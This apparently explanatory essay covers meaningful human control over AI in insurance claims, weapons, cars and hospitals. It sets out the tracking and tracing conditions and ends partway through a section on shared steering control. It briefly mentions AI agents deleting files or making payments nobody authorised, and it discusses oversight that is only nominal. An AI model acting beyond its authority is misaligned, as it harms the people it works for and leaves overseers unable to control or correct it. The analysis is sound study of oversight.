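# Meaningful Human Control and Shared Control Between People and AI in High-Stakes Work

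## What human control over AI means and why presence is not enough

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, and not only machines, direct consequential actions and can answer for them. A British campaign group coined the phrase in 2013 for weapons that pick their own targets. Writers on AI now also use it for self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and court decisions. Control is meaningful when a system's behavior reflects the relevant human reasons and some person can fairly answer for what it does. Putting a person in the process does not guarantee either condition, as a well-documented example from American health insurance shows.

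### Approval without control

In early 2022 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a letter signed by a doctor at his insurer, Cigna, refusing to pay for a $350 blood test because it was not "medically necessary". ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found from internal company records that the same doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a single month. Former employees said that a computer program compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis and flagged the mismatches, and that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening a patient's file. Over two months the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

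Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. According to Healthcare Dive, Cigna also says that the program, PxDx, does not use AI. That may well be right, since the former employees describe little more than a lookup table, but whether the program uses AI makes no difference for the doctor at the end of the process.

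If the program wrongly flags a claim that Cigna ought to pay, the doctor signs the refusal anyway, because the evidence of the error is in a file the doctor never sees. An automatic signature would produce the same letter. But the doctor's name makes it look as if a company doctor reviewed the claim, which many states require before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

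Van Terheyden appealed. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though a first test is meant to find one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and judged the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. That reviewer had the record, the time to read it and the power to change the outcome. Few patients get that far. One Cigna document estimated that 5% would appeal.

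A reviewer can have the patient's file and enough time to read it but still lack the authority to act on it. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, built an algorithm called nH Predict that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes internal documents that set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction. Staff who missed the target risked discipline and, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry for an investigation by the health news site STAT, dismissal. An employee who reads the whole chart and concludes that the patient is not ready to go home therefore has a strong personal reason to do nothing about it. UnitedHealth denies using the tool for coverage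 decisions, Healthcare Dive reported, and the lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna were ongoing in September 2026.

The same thing happens in war, where there is less time and the consequences are worse. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, cites documented cases of officers approving the output of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They used the time mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic, and did not examine or understand how the system had classified its targets.

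*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, argues that approval is little more than a formality unless the reviewer has useful evidence, enough time to weigh it, the right to intervene and some way to change the result. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds expertise and protection within the organisation, and calls an arrangement that lacks such conditions "fictional human oversight". It recommends testing whether reviewers have power over the result, whereas many organisations now treat a named reviewer as proof that they do.

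### In the loop and on the loop

High-stakes work is work in which a wrong decision can deprive someone of life, health, freedom or livelihood, such as deciding whether to operate on a patient. Professional judgement means using one's training to weigh a particular case that no rule settles in advance. A military commander uses it to decide whether the civilian harm expected from an attack would be excessive relative to the military gain.

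Two further terms describe the person's role. A human in the loop must approve each action, as the crew of a Reaper drone must give a command before the aircraft fires. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts unless the person intervenes, as when a driver watches the road, ready to take over, while the car steers itself.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises an action; and in machine learning, the person's feedback helps train the model. Someone who clicks "allow" for a software agent today may be doing all three at once, usually while trying to get other work done.

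Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons with the same "in the loop" and "on the loop" labels, which it helped popularise, and added "out of the loop" for weapons that select and attack targets with no human input. But it classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their human supervision was so limited. "In" and "on" describe a person's position but not what the person can do there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of every decision as the strongest form of control and the slowest, but warns that it decays into rubber-stamping as the volume of decisions grows.

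### How "meaningful" entered the weapons debate

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was less clear. A 2011 note had described an unmanned aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data, without human authorisation, as "only a small technical step" away. According to the note, this would be entirely legal, provided the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the laws of war.

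Article 36, a British group that works to prevent harm from weapons, set the promise beside the doctrine a month later. The result was Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the paper that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". Its complaint about plain "human control" was that the words exclude almost nothing. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, even when the weapon is fully autonomous. The group therefore asked for meaningful control over individual attacks, and said what that required at a minimum:

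- **Information:** the operator and the planners know the target area, why the system suggested a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- **Action:** a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The word "individual" matters as much as "meaningful", because without it one decision to launch could cover many attacks whose targets and surroundings no person had considered.

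Article 36 defended the word "meaningful" in later papers. Article 36 (2015) argued that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them. Article 36 (2016) started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without clear awareness, does not have substantive control. It follows that some control is necessary and must be substantial. The group acknowledged in the 2016 paper that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same thing undefined. It preferred "meaningful" as a more general word that comes from a principle rather than from results and suggests human meaning rather than bureaucratic procedure.

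The idea of meaningful human control caught on quickly. Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. When states opened talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014, many of them welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explained that the phrase appealed because, compared with talk of a human in the loop, it refers directly to control, draws attention to the quality of that control and implies that people are responsible. UNIDIR also noticed that speakers had begun to leave out what the control applied to. Control over individual attacks, over a weapon system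 and over its critical functions are different demands, and a state can accept one while refusing another.

Critics objected that the term was vague. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a definition it could become an appealing catchphrase that only seemed to solve the problem. They agreed about what it should rule out, such as a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button each time a light bulb goes on. That person fires the weapon but has no meaningful control over it. But they thought some campaigners' standards were wildly unrealistic. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody has had full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that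 even a thrown rock can't be called back.

One proposed standard for meaningful human control of weapons requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to have enough information to judge whether the action is lawful. The weapon must also have been tested, and the operators trained to use it. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range meets this standard, even though all the information comes from sensors and computers, because the pilot combines it with other knowledge and makes a judgement.

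On one view of human control, being present is not enough to give a person control over a system. Nor does the person have to approve each of the system's actions to control it. For example, by 2015 at least 30 countries had automatic defences against incoming missiles and rockets. No person approves each shot, since there may be no time. People instead set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and watch it so that they can switch it off.

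*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) cites legal and ethical scholars who insist that an operator must make a decision close in time to every attack. Many missile defences guard one place against a narrow class of threats, and UNIDIR noted that such stationary systems might justify more autonomy than weapons that travel in search of targets. The example of missile defences therefore gives little support to autonomy in a weapon that roams a city looking for people.

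### From weapons to cars, clinics and courts

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, did the most to extend the idea of meaningful human control beyond the military. They wanted an account that engineers could design for, in cars as well as weapons. In 2016 a driver died when a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for a piece of sky. The driver was present in the ordinary sense, but that was not enough to prevent the crash.

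The two philosophers give several reasons why a person's presence is not enough. The person may be able to influence part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may lack the information or options to do anything useful. Even someone with real causal power may be unable to respond in the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the machine can do. Holding such a person responsible would be unfair, and courts might refuse to do it. The result is a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly answer for a harm. As a remedy, the philosophers propose that a system should respond to the relevant human reasons and facts (tracking) and that its results should lead back to at least one person who understood it (tracing).

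By 2025 the phrase "meaningful human control" was in use across many fields. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) applies it to autonomous driving, medical diagnosis and judicial assistance. (Its introduction credits the concept to the Delft philosophers, but a later section correctly credits the term to Article 36.) The paper argues that a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must be able to change it, and that the change must take effect. If the software overrides the correction, the physician's authority is only nominal.

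Article 36 could define human control in terms of the "attack", a unit that the laws of war already recognise. Hospitals and benefits offices have no agreed equivalent, so somebody has to decide whether a person must control each case, each type of case or the system as a whole. Much of the disagreement about human control outside the military is about that choice.

### Four ways to share control

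A shared-control arrangement is any set division of influence over an outcome between a person and an AI system. There are four main kinds:

- In simultaneous control, person and machine act on the same task at the same time, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the wheel.
- In traded control they take turns, so that one is in charge while the other waits or watches.
- In a case-by-case division, the AI system decides some cases and passes the rest to a professional, a rule known as deferral.
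- In supervision, a person sets goals and limits, watches or reviews the work, and steps in when needed.

By late 2026 these arrangements are routine, and AI systems do more than advise. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction, write software and run workflows for companies. They can also delete files or make payments that nobody authorised. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who must follow more intermediate steps than they can meaningfully review, and who approve one request after another until they stop paying attention. This year the US government began a project called WISeR, which uses machine learning and clinical review to judge whether Medicare should cover certain services. It runs in six states until December 2031, according to Undark (2026). A qualified clinician must review every denial, but the digital-rights group EFF points out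 that the private vendors earn money from the spending they prevent, and that within months medical providers were reporting improper denials and long delays. What the clinicians see, how long they have and what happens when they disagree determine whether they are in the position of the Cigna doctors or of the outside reviewer who overturned one of those doctors' refusals.

That leaves three questions: what makes control meaningful, how a person and an AI system can divide it, and whether professionals should keep making the decision at all.

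## Two conditions for meaningful control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of meaningful control on a theory from the philosophy of free will, where philosophers ask when people are responsible for what they do. Most people would blame a driver who swerves into a cyclist on purpose and excuse a driver who swerves into one during a seizure. Both drivers turned the wheel, so the difference lies in the kind of control they had. Someone who can describe that difference can then look for it when a person acts through a weapon, a car or a diagnostic program.

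In the philosophy of free will, incompatibilists hold that people are responsible only if they have a power of decision independent of ordinary causes such as genes, brain chemistry and upbringing. Some of them conclude that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes, provided they had rational control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory because it allows a machine's design to affect whether people remain responsible when the machine takes over part of a decision. If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans have, it might disappear in such cases however well engineers designed the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not claim to have settled the wider debate.

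### Guidance control

The theory comes from a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires the mechanism behind the action, meaning whatever decision process led to it, to respond to reasons and to be the person's own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and change the action accordingly. This standard is moderate because nobody responds to every good reason. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in trouble in the street, know they ought to help, and still be unable to go outside. The phobia stops them from acting on the reason, so blaming them would be unfair. Powerful drugs and some brain injuries have the same effect.

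A mechanism is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which means they see that their decisions affect the world, accept that others may praise or blame them for the effects, and have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it and knew it was random. By contrast, a brainwashed person's decisions may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons belong to whoever did the brainwashing.

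Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the account from people to machines by treating the machine as part of the mechanism. Some philosophers of mind already argue that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon decides to attack partly through the weapon, just as someone who tosses a coin decides partly through the coin. The "system" that has to be under control is therefore the whole arrangement, which for a self-driving car includes the driver, the software, the road and the traffic laws. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

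### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to solve a puzzle about knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan is watching the Wimbledon final and leaves the room when Federer is close to beating Nadal. While the fan is away, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final between the same two players. The fan returns, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that Federer is champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The fan's belief is true and rests on good evidence, yet few people would call it knowledge.

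Nozick's explanation is that the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. To know something, a person has to meet two further requirements besides having a true belief:

- If it were not the case, the person would not believe it.
- If it were the case, the person would believe it.

A thermometer tracks temperature in this sense. Its mercury would be lower if the room were colder, and would not move if only the humidity changed.

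Both of Nozick's requirements are about situations that may never have happened, so a good record is not enough to show that a system meets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures without a mistake, but it had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not.

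The program fails both conditionals. The first requires that it not label an animal a wolf if the animal isn't one, but it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. The second requires that it label an animal a wolf if the animal is one, but it would miss a wolf standing on grass. Measuring its accuracy on pictures like the ones it had already seen would not have revealed either failure.

Meaningful control requires a system to track, or respond to, both the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons. A weapon whose sensors check for children near the target tracks the facts if it would report children only when they are there, and would do so whenever they are. The presence of children gives the commander a reason to hold fire, and the weapon tracks that reason if their presence would also stop the attack. The philosophers add that a system should meet this condition "demonstrably and verifiably",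 however many layers of software separate a person from the final effect. They compare a system that fails the condition to a person acting under a phobia, because a human mind may have caused the behavior without having rational control over it.

A designer can improve tracking by changing the machine's surroundings instead of the machine. If automated cars can't deal safely with cyclists, a city can give the cars their own lanes so that they don't encounter cyclists.

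### Tracing

Responsibility for a harm often depends on what someone did earlier. A very drunk driver who causes a crash may have been unable to control the car. People still hold the driver responsible, because the driver was sober when they chose to drink and knew they would be driving later. If somebody had slipped a drug into the driver's tea, that person would be responsible instead, by the same reasoning.

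The drunk driver case involves one person at two times, but an AI system involves many people and machines, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea with an example from aviation. Modern airliners have a collision avoidance system that can steer the plane sharply out of danger. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, though they can override it. If a pilot's cockpit leaves no way to avoid a crash, whether the pilot is responsible depends on what happened earlier. Pilots have a duty to check, or have others check, that their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. No pilot can inspect everything, so pilots rely on engineers, mechanics, inspectors and managers. If the pilot did the proper checks and an engineer did not, responsibility traces back to the engineer. Designers also have a duty to build systems that their users can check.

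The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

The same person has to meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's exact limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, because nobody has trained them properly. No one person in the organisation has both the necessary knowledge and the necessary sense of responsibility, so no one can fairly answer for what the weapon does.

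The philosophers draw on Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general who has no realistic chance of judging these things does not meet the tracing condition, even if the rules make it the general's duty to judge them. The condition is also meant to prevent harm by ensuring that somebody is able and motivated to step in before anything goes wrong.

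Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the account is deliberately vague about how much a person has to understand, so that it can apply to many kinds of system. Knowing how a system usually behaves might be enough, or the person might need expert knowledge of its workings. Liu and Xu take the demanding view that people must understand how an AI system makes its decisions.

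In one of Kozlovski's examples, Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects an applicant named April on the recommendation of an accredited program. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds for thinking that it is not. He knows he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing he is discriminating against her. With an explanation of the recommendation, he might have found out. Kozlovski therefore regards explanations as a common and often effective way to achieve tracing, though not the whole of tracing, and quotes Santoni de Sio's later view that they are neither necessary nor sufficient. That seems right in Herbert's case, since a supplier that tested the program for bias and expected to answer for the result could have protected April without explaining anything to Herbert.

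### Proximal and distal reasons

People usually have several reasons for the same action. A driver turns right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and goes home to rest before work the next day. Reasons close to the action, such as wanting to turn right, are called proximal, while those further back, such as plans, are called distal. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, applies this distinction to machines, with distal reasons describing why a system adopts a strategy and proximal reasons describing how it carries the strategy out.

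A system can get each action right and still miss a person's broader goal. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows when it should, merges correctly and yields to every pedestrian. But the driver planned to get home safely rather than quickly, and the car does not follow that plan. AI agents can likewise carry out each instruction correctly and defeat the purpose of the task.

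The car in the fatal 2016 crash, which failed to distinguish a truck from the sky, would have slowed if the driver had braked in time, so it responded to proximal reasons. But the driver also intended to arrive safely, and once he stopped watching the road, nothing in the car acted on that intention. A car that slowed down and pulled over when its driver ignored repeated warnings would have served that intention better, and it would also have been more automated. More automation can therefore mean more human control, as long as it responds to the right reasons.

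The scale from proximal to distal extends beyond the driver to traffic laws and social norms, which express the reasons of lawmakers and of society. Engineers could build in a rule that the car follows a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. Kozlovski describes such a car taking control back from its driver to prevent a collision. Few drivers would object to that, but the same rule lets a government's reasons override the driver's plans every time they conflict. A rule that gave more weight to the driver's freedom would be just as easy to state, and the scale does not show which rule is better.

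### Four properties that engineers can design for

Tracking and tracing describe what a controlled system is like, but engineers also need to know how to build one. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties to aim for. The group of engineers, designers and philosophers, which included van den Hoven, applied each property to a partly automated car and to a hiring program that scores video interviews on the candidate's face, words and tone of voice.

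The first property is a morally bounded operating domain. Car makers already define the roads, weather and traffic in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also define what the system ought to do. Everybody knows that a hammer shouldn't be used as a weapon, but somebody has to work out an AI system's limits and write them down. For the hiring program, these limits might cover the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the candidates' interest in deciding how to present themselves. Engineers can enforce some limits directly, as when an aircraft's software blocks commands that would take the plane outside its safe range. Moral limits are blurrier, so people need to be able to decide when the system should depart from them and whether to use it at all.

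Next, the people and the AI system need compatible representations of the task and of each other. Their representations are incompatible if, for example, a driver believes that the car is steering but its software has assigned the steering to the driver. An employer, an applicant and a hiring program may also each use a different definition of "creativity".

The third property matches responsibility to ability and authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take the rule from earlier work on human-machine systems, and it fits on one line:

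ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over things they are able to control, and responsibility only for things they have authority over. Being able to control something includes having the time and tools to do so, so a car that warns its driver at the last second leaves the driver with authority over the car but too little time to control it. The insurance cases in the previous section break this rule in different ways. Cigna's doctors had the authority to decide claims but not the ability, while naviHealth's employees were able to judge a case but risked discipline for acting on their judgement.

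Finally, what the machine does should be explicitly linked to what people decided. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it. An investigator should later be able to start from any outcome and readily find the human decisions that led to it, so organisations have to keep records of those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition. A responsible person might exist without anyone being able to find them, especially when many people and several AI systems contributed to the result.

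The group holds that a system completely lacking any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four may still fall short. Each property is also a matter of degree. Researchers have begun to measure meaningful human control with real drivers. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, combines what drivers report with how they behave.

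### An invented example: the sepsis alarm

Calvert finds that researchers have not yet developed explicit frameworks for meaningful human control in healthcare, and says this is because a clinician is always clearly in charge of the software. That is a weak reason to do without a framework, since the Cigna doctors were also in charge on paper. The fictional example below, about a hospital alarm, shows how the two conditions might apply.

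Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The alarm is a program that reads each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and blood tests every few minutes and pages a nurse when the readings suggest sepsis. The nurse examines the patient and can call a doctor, who decides whether to give antibiotics. The staff want to catch sepsis early, avoid giving antibiotics to people who don't need them, and respect the wishes of dying patients who have chosen comfort care only.

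In the version that passes, the hospital has tested the alarm on cases that would expose a shortcut, such as patients whose sepsis no doctor had yet suspected and patients with a fever but no infection. The alarm goes off only for the patients with sepsis. When a patient chooses comfort care, the pages about that patient stop. If the doctors decide they are giving too many antibiotics, the medical director can raise the threshold. She has read the test results and knows that the supplier trained the program only on adults, so she allows it only on adult wards. She also accepts that patients' families may hold her to account if it fails.

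In another version of the case, the program has learned to detect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis instead of sepsis itself. In the old records that the supplier used for training, doctors had usually ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, before anyone wrote down "sepsis". The program learned to look for that order, which plays the same role here as the snow in the earlier example. The program is nearly always right on those records. On the ward, however, it pages the nurse about patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, and it misses the septic patient whom nobody has examined and who needs the alarm most. This version therefore fails the tracking condition. It still meets the tracing condition, because the medical director understands the flaw, keeps the alarm running until a replacement arrives and accepts the blame for what happens meanwhile.

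The opposite failure can occur with the good program, which works well on the adult wards where it runs. The supplier's engineers know that it was never trained on children's readings, but they consider its use the hospital's business and don't expect anyone to ask them about it. The manual doesn't mention the limit, and the medical director has no way to find out about it. The director accepts full responsibility for the alarm and believes that it works at any age. The alarm has been right for every patient so far, so tracking holds for now, but no single person both understands the program and expects to answer for it. Then, one crowded winter, the children's ward sends some of its patients upstairs, and the alarm misses a case.

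The repairs also differ. A warning in the manual and some training would largely restore tracing, but no amount of training for the director would make the other alarm detect sepsis.

### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, whether they belong to an operator, a designer, a lawmaker or someone else involved. They suggest that an automated car should follow traffic laws and some unwritten customs of the road, but possibly not an individual driver's peculiar reading of them. Choosing the relevant reasons is a moral decision, so two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular car meets it.

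The word "reason" is also ambiguous. A driver who believes that a bridge is open has a motivating reason to take it, meaning a consideration that moves them to act. If the bridge has collapsed, the driver has a normative reason not to take it, meaning a fact that counts against it. People can be wrong about their normative reasons, and a system that follows their motives will copy the mistake. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports an argument that tracking has to concern normative reasons, since a system that responds only to what moves its user is not under meaningful control. The theory of guidance control supports this reading. A drug addict acts on very strong motives but lacks the ability to respond to good reasons for stopping.

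But the normative reading also has a problem. Some moral theories hold that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they are reasons for everyone. On a simple utilitarian view, for example, if an action would make the world better, the driver, the designer and the regulator all have the same reason to bring it about. Because everyone shares that reason, finding that a car responds to it doesn't show who is responsible for the car, so tracking fails if it is supposed to help identify that person.

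A defender of the account can respond in three ways. One is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting some widely held moral theories. Another is to return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but this loses the support of the theory of guidance control. The third is to identify who is responsible through tracing alone, not tracking. This option concedes the least, because tracing already requires a person who understands the system and can expect to answer for it, and tracking would still serve to make the system behave well.

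Kozlovski doubts that systems should respond only to normative reasons. Suppose a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the addict will lose the money saved for a child's education. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. It seems much clearer that the car should refuse to run over a neighbor's flower bed. Someone has to decide the limits of a person's right to make bad choices, and the difference between motivating and normative reasons does not settle where those limits lie.

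Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons do not always determine which option to choose. A patient may have to choose between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without pain. Often neither option is better, yet they are not equally good in a way that would make it sensible to toss a coin. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. A system could therefore identify every relevant reason and weigh each one correctly without finding an answer.

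None of the refinements described so far removes the difficulty. The reasons that fail to settle a choice are often normative ones. A morally bounded operating domain excludes unacceptable options but can leave several acceptable ones. Ranking distal reasons above proximal ones doesn't help when two distal reasons conflict. Some philosophers would adopt a more precise definition of "better". Ruth Chang argues instead that people can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. Kozlovski leaves the solution to later research. If Chang is right, a program that picks one of the two treatments without telling the patient takes away a choice that was the patient's to make. A better program would tell the patient that the reasons do not settle the choice and let the patient decide.

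### How much tracking is enough?

No system responds to every relevant reason in every situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody has to set a reasonable threshold, and that it will vary. For example, a robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also leave the threshold open and call for a close study of each case. The account makes disagreements more specific, though a critic may object that it keeps some of the vagueness it was meant to remove. People who disagree about the sepsis alarm can now say which patients it should respond to and how often it may miss one, which they could not do with the word "meaningful" alone.

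Tests can help to set the threshold. Some driving software is a single large model that takes in camera images and produces a decision, with no intermediate steps that an engineer could compare with human reasons. *CARE Drive* (2026) therefore proposes to test such models from the outside by checking whether their decisions change systematically when testers give them explicit human reasons. This comes close to testing Nozick's conditionals one by one. Like any such test, it can cover only the situations that testers think of, so a tester who never tried a photograph of a husky in the snow would have passed the wolf program.

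Tracing is hard to measure for a different reason, since it depends on what people understand. Calvert describes a method for automated driving that rates how much meaningful control each person involved can exert and combines the ratings into a score. The score makes it easier to compare two designs, but it doesn't establish what score is high enough.

### Control without the operator

On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control even if its operator has no control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that meaningful control depends on whether the system sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of some people along the chain. For example, a train passenger has no influence over the brakes, but the train still runs according to the reasons of its driver, its engineers and the people who wrote the timetable and safety rules.

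In the weapons debate, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven fall between scholars who want an operator to decide on every attack and others who think an autonomous weapon is under sufficient control if commanders have followed an established procedure, such as NATO's for choosing targets, before sending it out. They agree with the second group that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that present procedures achieve it, because commanders may not understand the weapon or feel responsible for what it does. They also think current weapons are likely to fail the tracking condition in unpredictable surroundings, where a machine would have to tell a civilian from someone who only looks like one. Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, goes further and argues that militaries can permissibly use weapons that select and attack targets with no human input or oversight at the time.

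Another challenge is that human control may be the wrong goal. Calvert discusses a proposal by the engineer Mary Cummings to replace meaningful human control of weapons with "meaningful human certification". People make mistakes when they work with automation, and machines already do some tasks better, so Cummings would have experts certify the machines for those tasks. Calvert replies that certifying a machine is itself a way for people to control it, and belongs under tracing. This is fair as long as the certifiers understand the machine and expect to answer for it. Relying on certification also makes their work very important, but engineers do not yet have established methods for testing such systems rigorously.

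Operators should therefore be blamed only for what they can control. If a designer or regulator has the real control, that designer or regulator is responsible, and an organisation can't fairly hold the operator responsible instead. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against making the operator a scapegoat. Separating responsibility from control can create different kinds of responsibility gap.

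### Bad goals

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. They describe a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to gain a military advantage, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander, who understands it, is plainly to blame. Both conditions are met even though the attack is a crime. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also concede that their four properties do not prevent people from deliberately building or using a system unethically.

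The concession is hard to reconcile with the normative reading of tracking. If a system has to respond to good reasons, the commander's weapon fails because it responds only to bad ones. It passes only if the commander's own motives count as the relevant reasons. Defenders of the account therefore have to choose between requiring good reasons and accepting any human reasons. The first choice makes "meaningful human control" depend heavily on moral judgments, which people will dispute. The second allows a war criminal to have perfect control, but it separates the question of who is in control from whether they are doing right, and a court trying the commander would need to answer both.

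## Sharing control of vehicles and surgical robots

How much control a driver has over a partly automated car depends on how its designers divided the steering. The basic choice is between simultaneous and traded control, which the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished in 1978 while working on underwater robots. One car can combine the two, for example when the driver steers together with a lane-keeping system while cruise control handles the speed alone.

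### What engineers mean by shared control

Sheridan and Verplank called any simultaneous control "sharing". In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) used a narrower definition, in which a person and a robot share control when they interact in a single cycle of perceiving and acting. The task must be a changing one that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances.

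The definition excludes several things that people often call shared control. Traded control doesn't qualify, because the person and the machine do not act together. A beep that warns of a car in the next lane doesn't qualify either, because it only helps the driver perceive, and the driver still does all the acting. Decision support, such as a program that recommends a diagnosis, is excluded for the same reason. So is the software that stabilises some military jets, but in this case because no pilot could do the stabilising unaided.

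Other researchers use the term more broadly, mainly because they disagree about what control is. Those who think of control as moving a wheel look for two forces on the wheel, while those who think of it as choosing what to do may say that a person shares control with a computer when both suggest options and the person picks one. Abbink and colleagues accept that people and machines can share plans and decisions as well as movements, as when a wheelchair user and an intelligent wheelchair both influence whether to take the next turn. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) complain that even specialists apply the term to any imperfect automation in which a person plays a vital part. The broad usage suits hospitals and insurers, where the work involves no steering, but in a car it hides the important difference between a driver who is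 already steering when something goes wrong and one who is not.

Abbink and colleagues add three "axioms", which are really recommendations for engineers:

- **Design:** each party should directly feel how the other is changing its intended action, without waiting to see what the vehicle does. The machine should behave enough like a person to keep conflicts rare. When a conflict does occur, the person needs the time and ability to influence the machine.
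- **Use:** simultaneous control does most for safety where conditions can quickly go beyond what the designers planned for. It does most for performance where human ability is the main limit and the machine makes up for it.
- **Testing:** researchers should test a system outside the conditions it was built for as well as inside them.

In making the recommendation about testing, Abbink and colleagues admitted that they and other groups had usually tested their systems on the tasks the systems were designed for, so the tests could not expose the systems' limits. They believed that simultaneous control would avoid many of the known problems of traded control, but conceded in 2018 that solid evidence was lacking.

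### Blending two commands

The simplest way to combine two steering commands is to average them, which engineers call input mixing. The software takes the angle the driver asks for and the angle the machine has calculated, and sends a weighted average to the road wheels:

u = (1 − a) · human + a · machine

Here u is the angle the car uses, and a is the machine's share of the influence, from 0 (the driver alone) to 1 (the machine alone).

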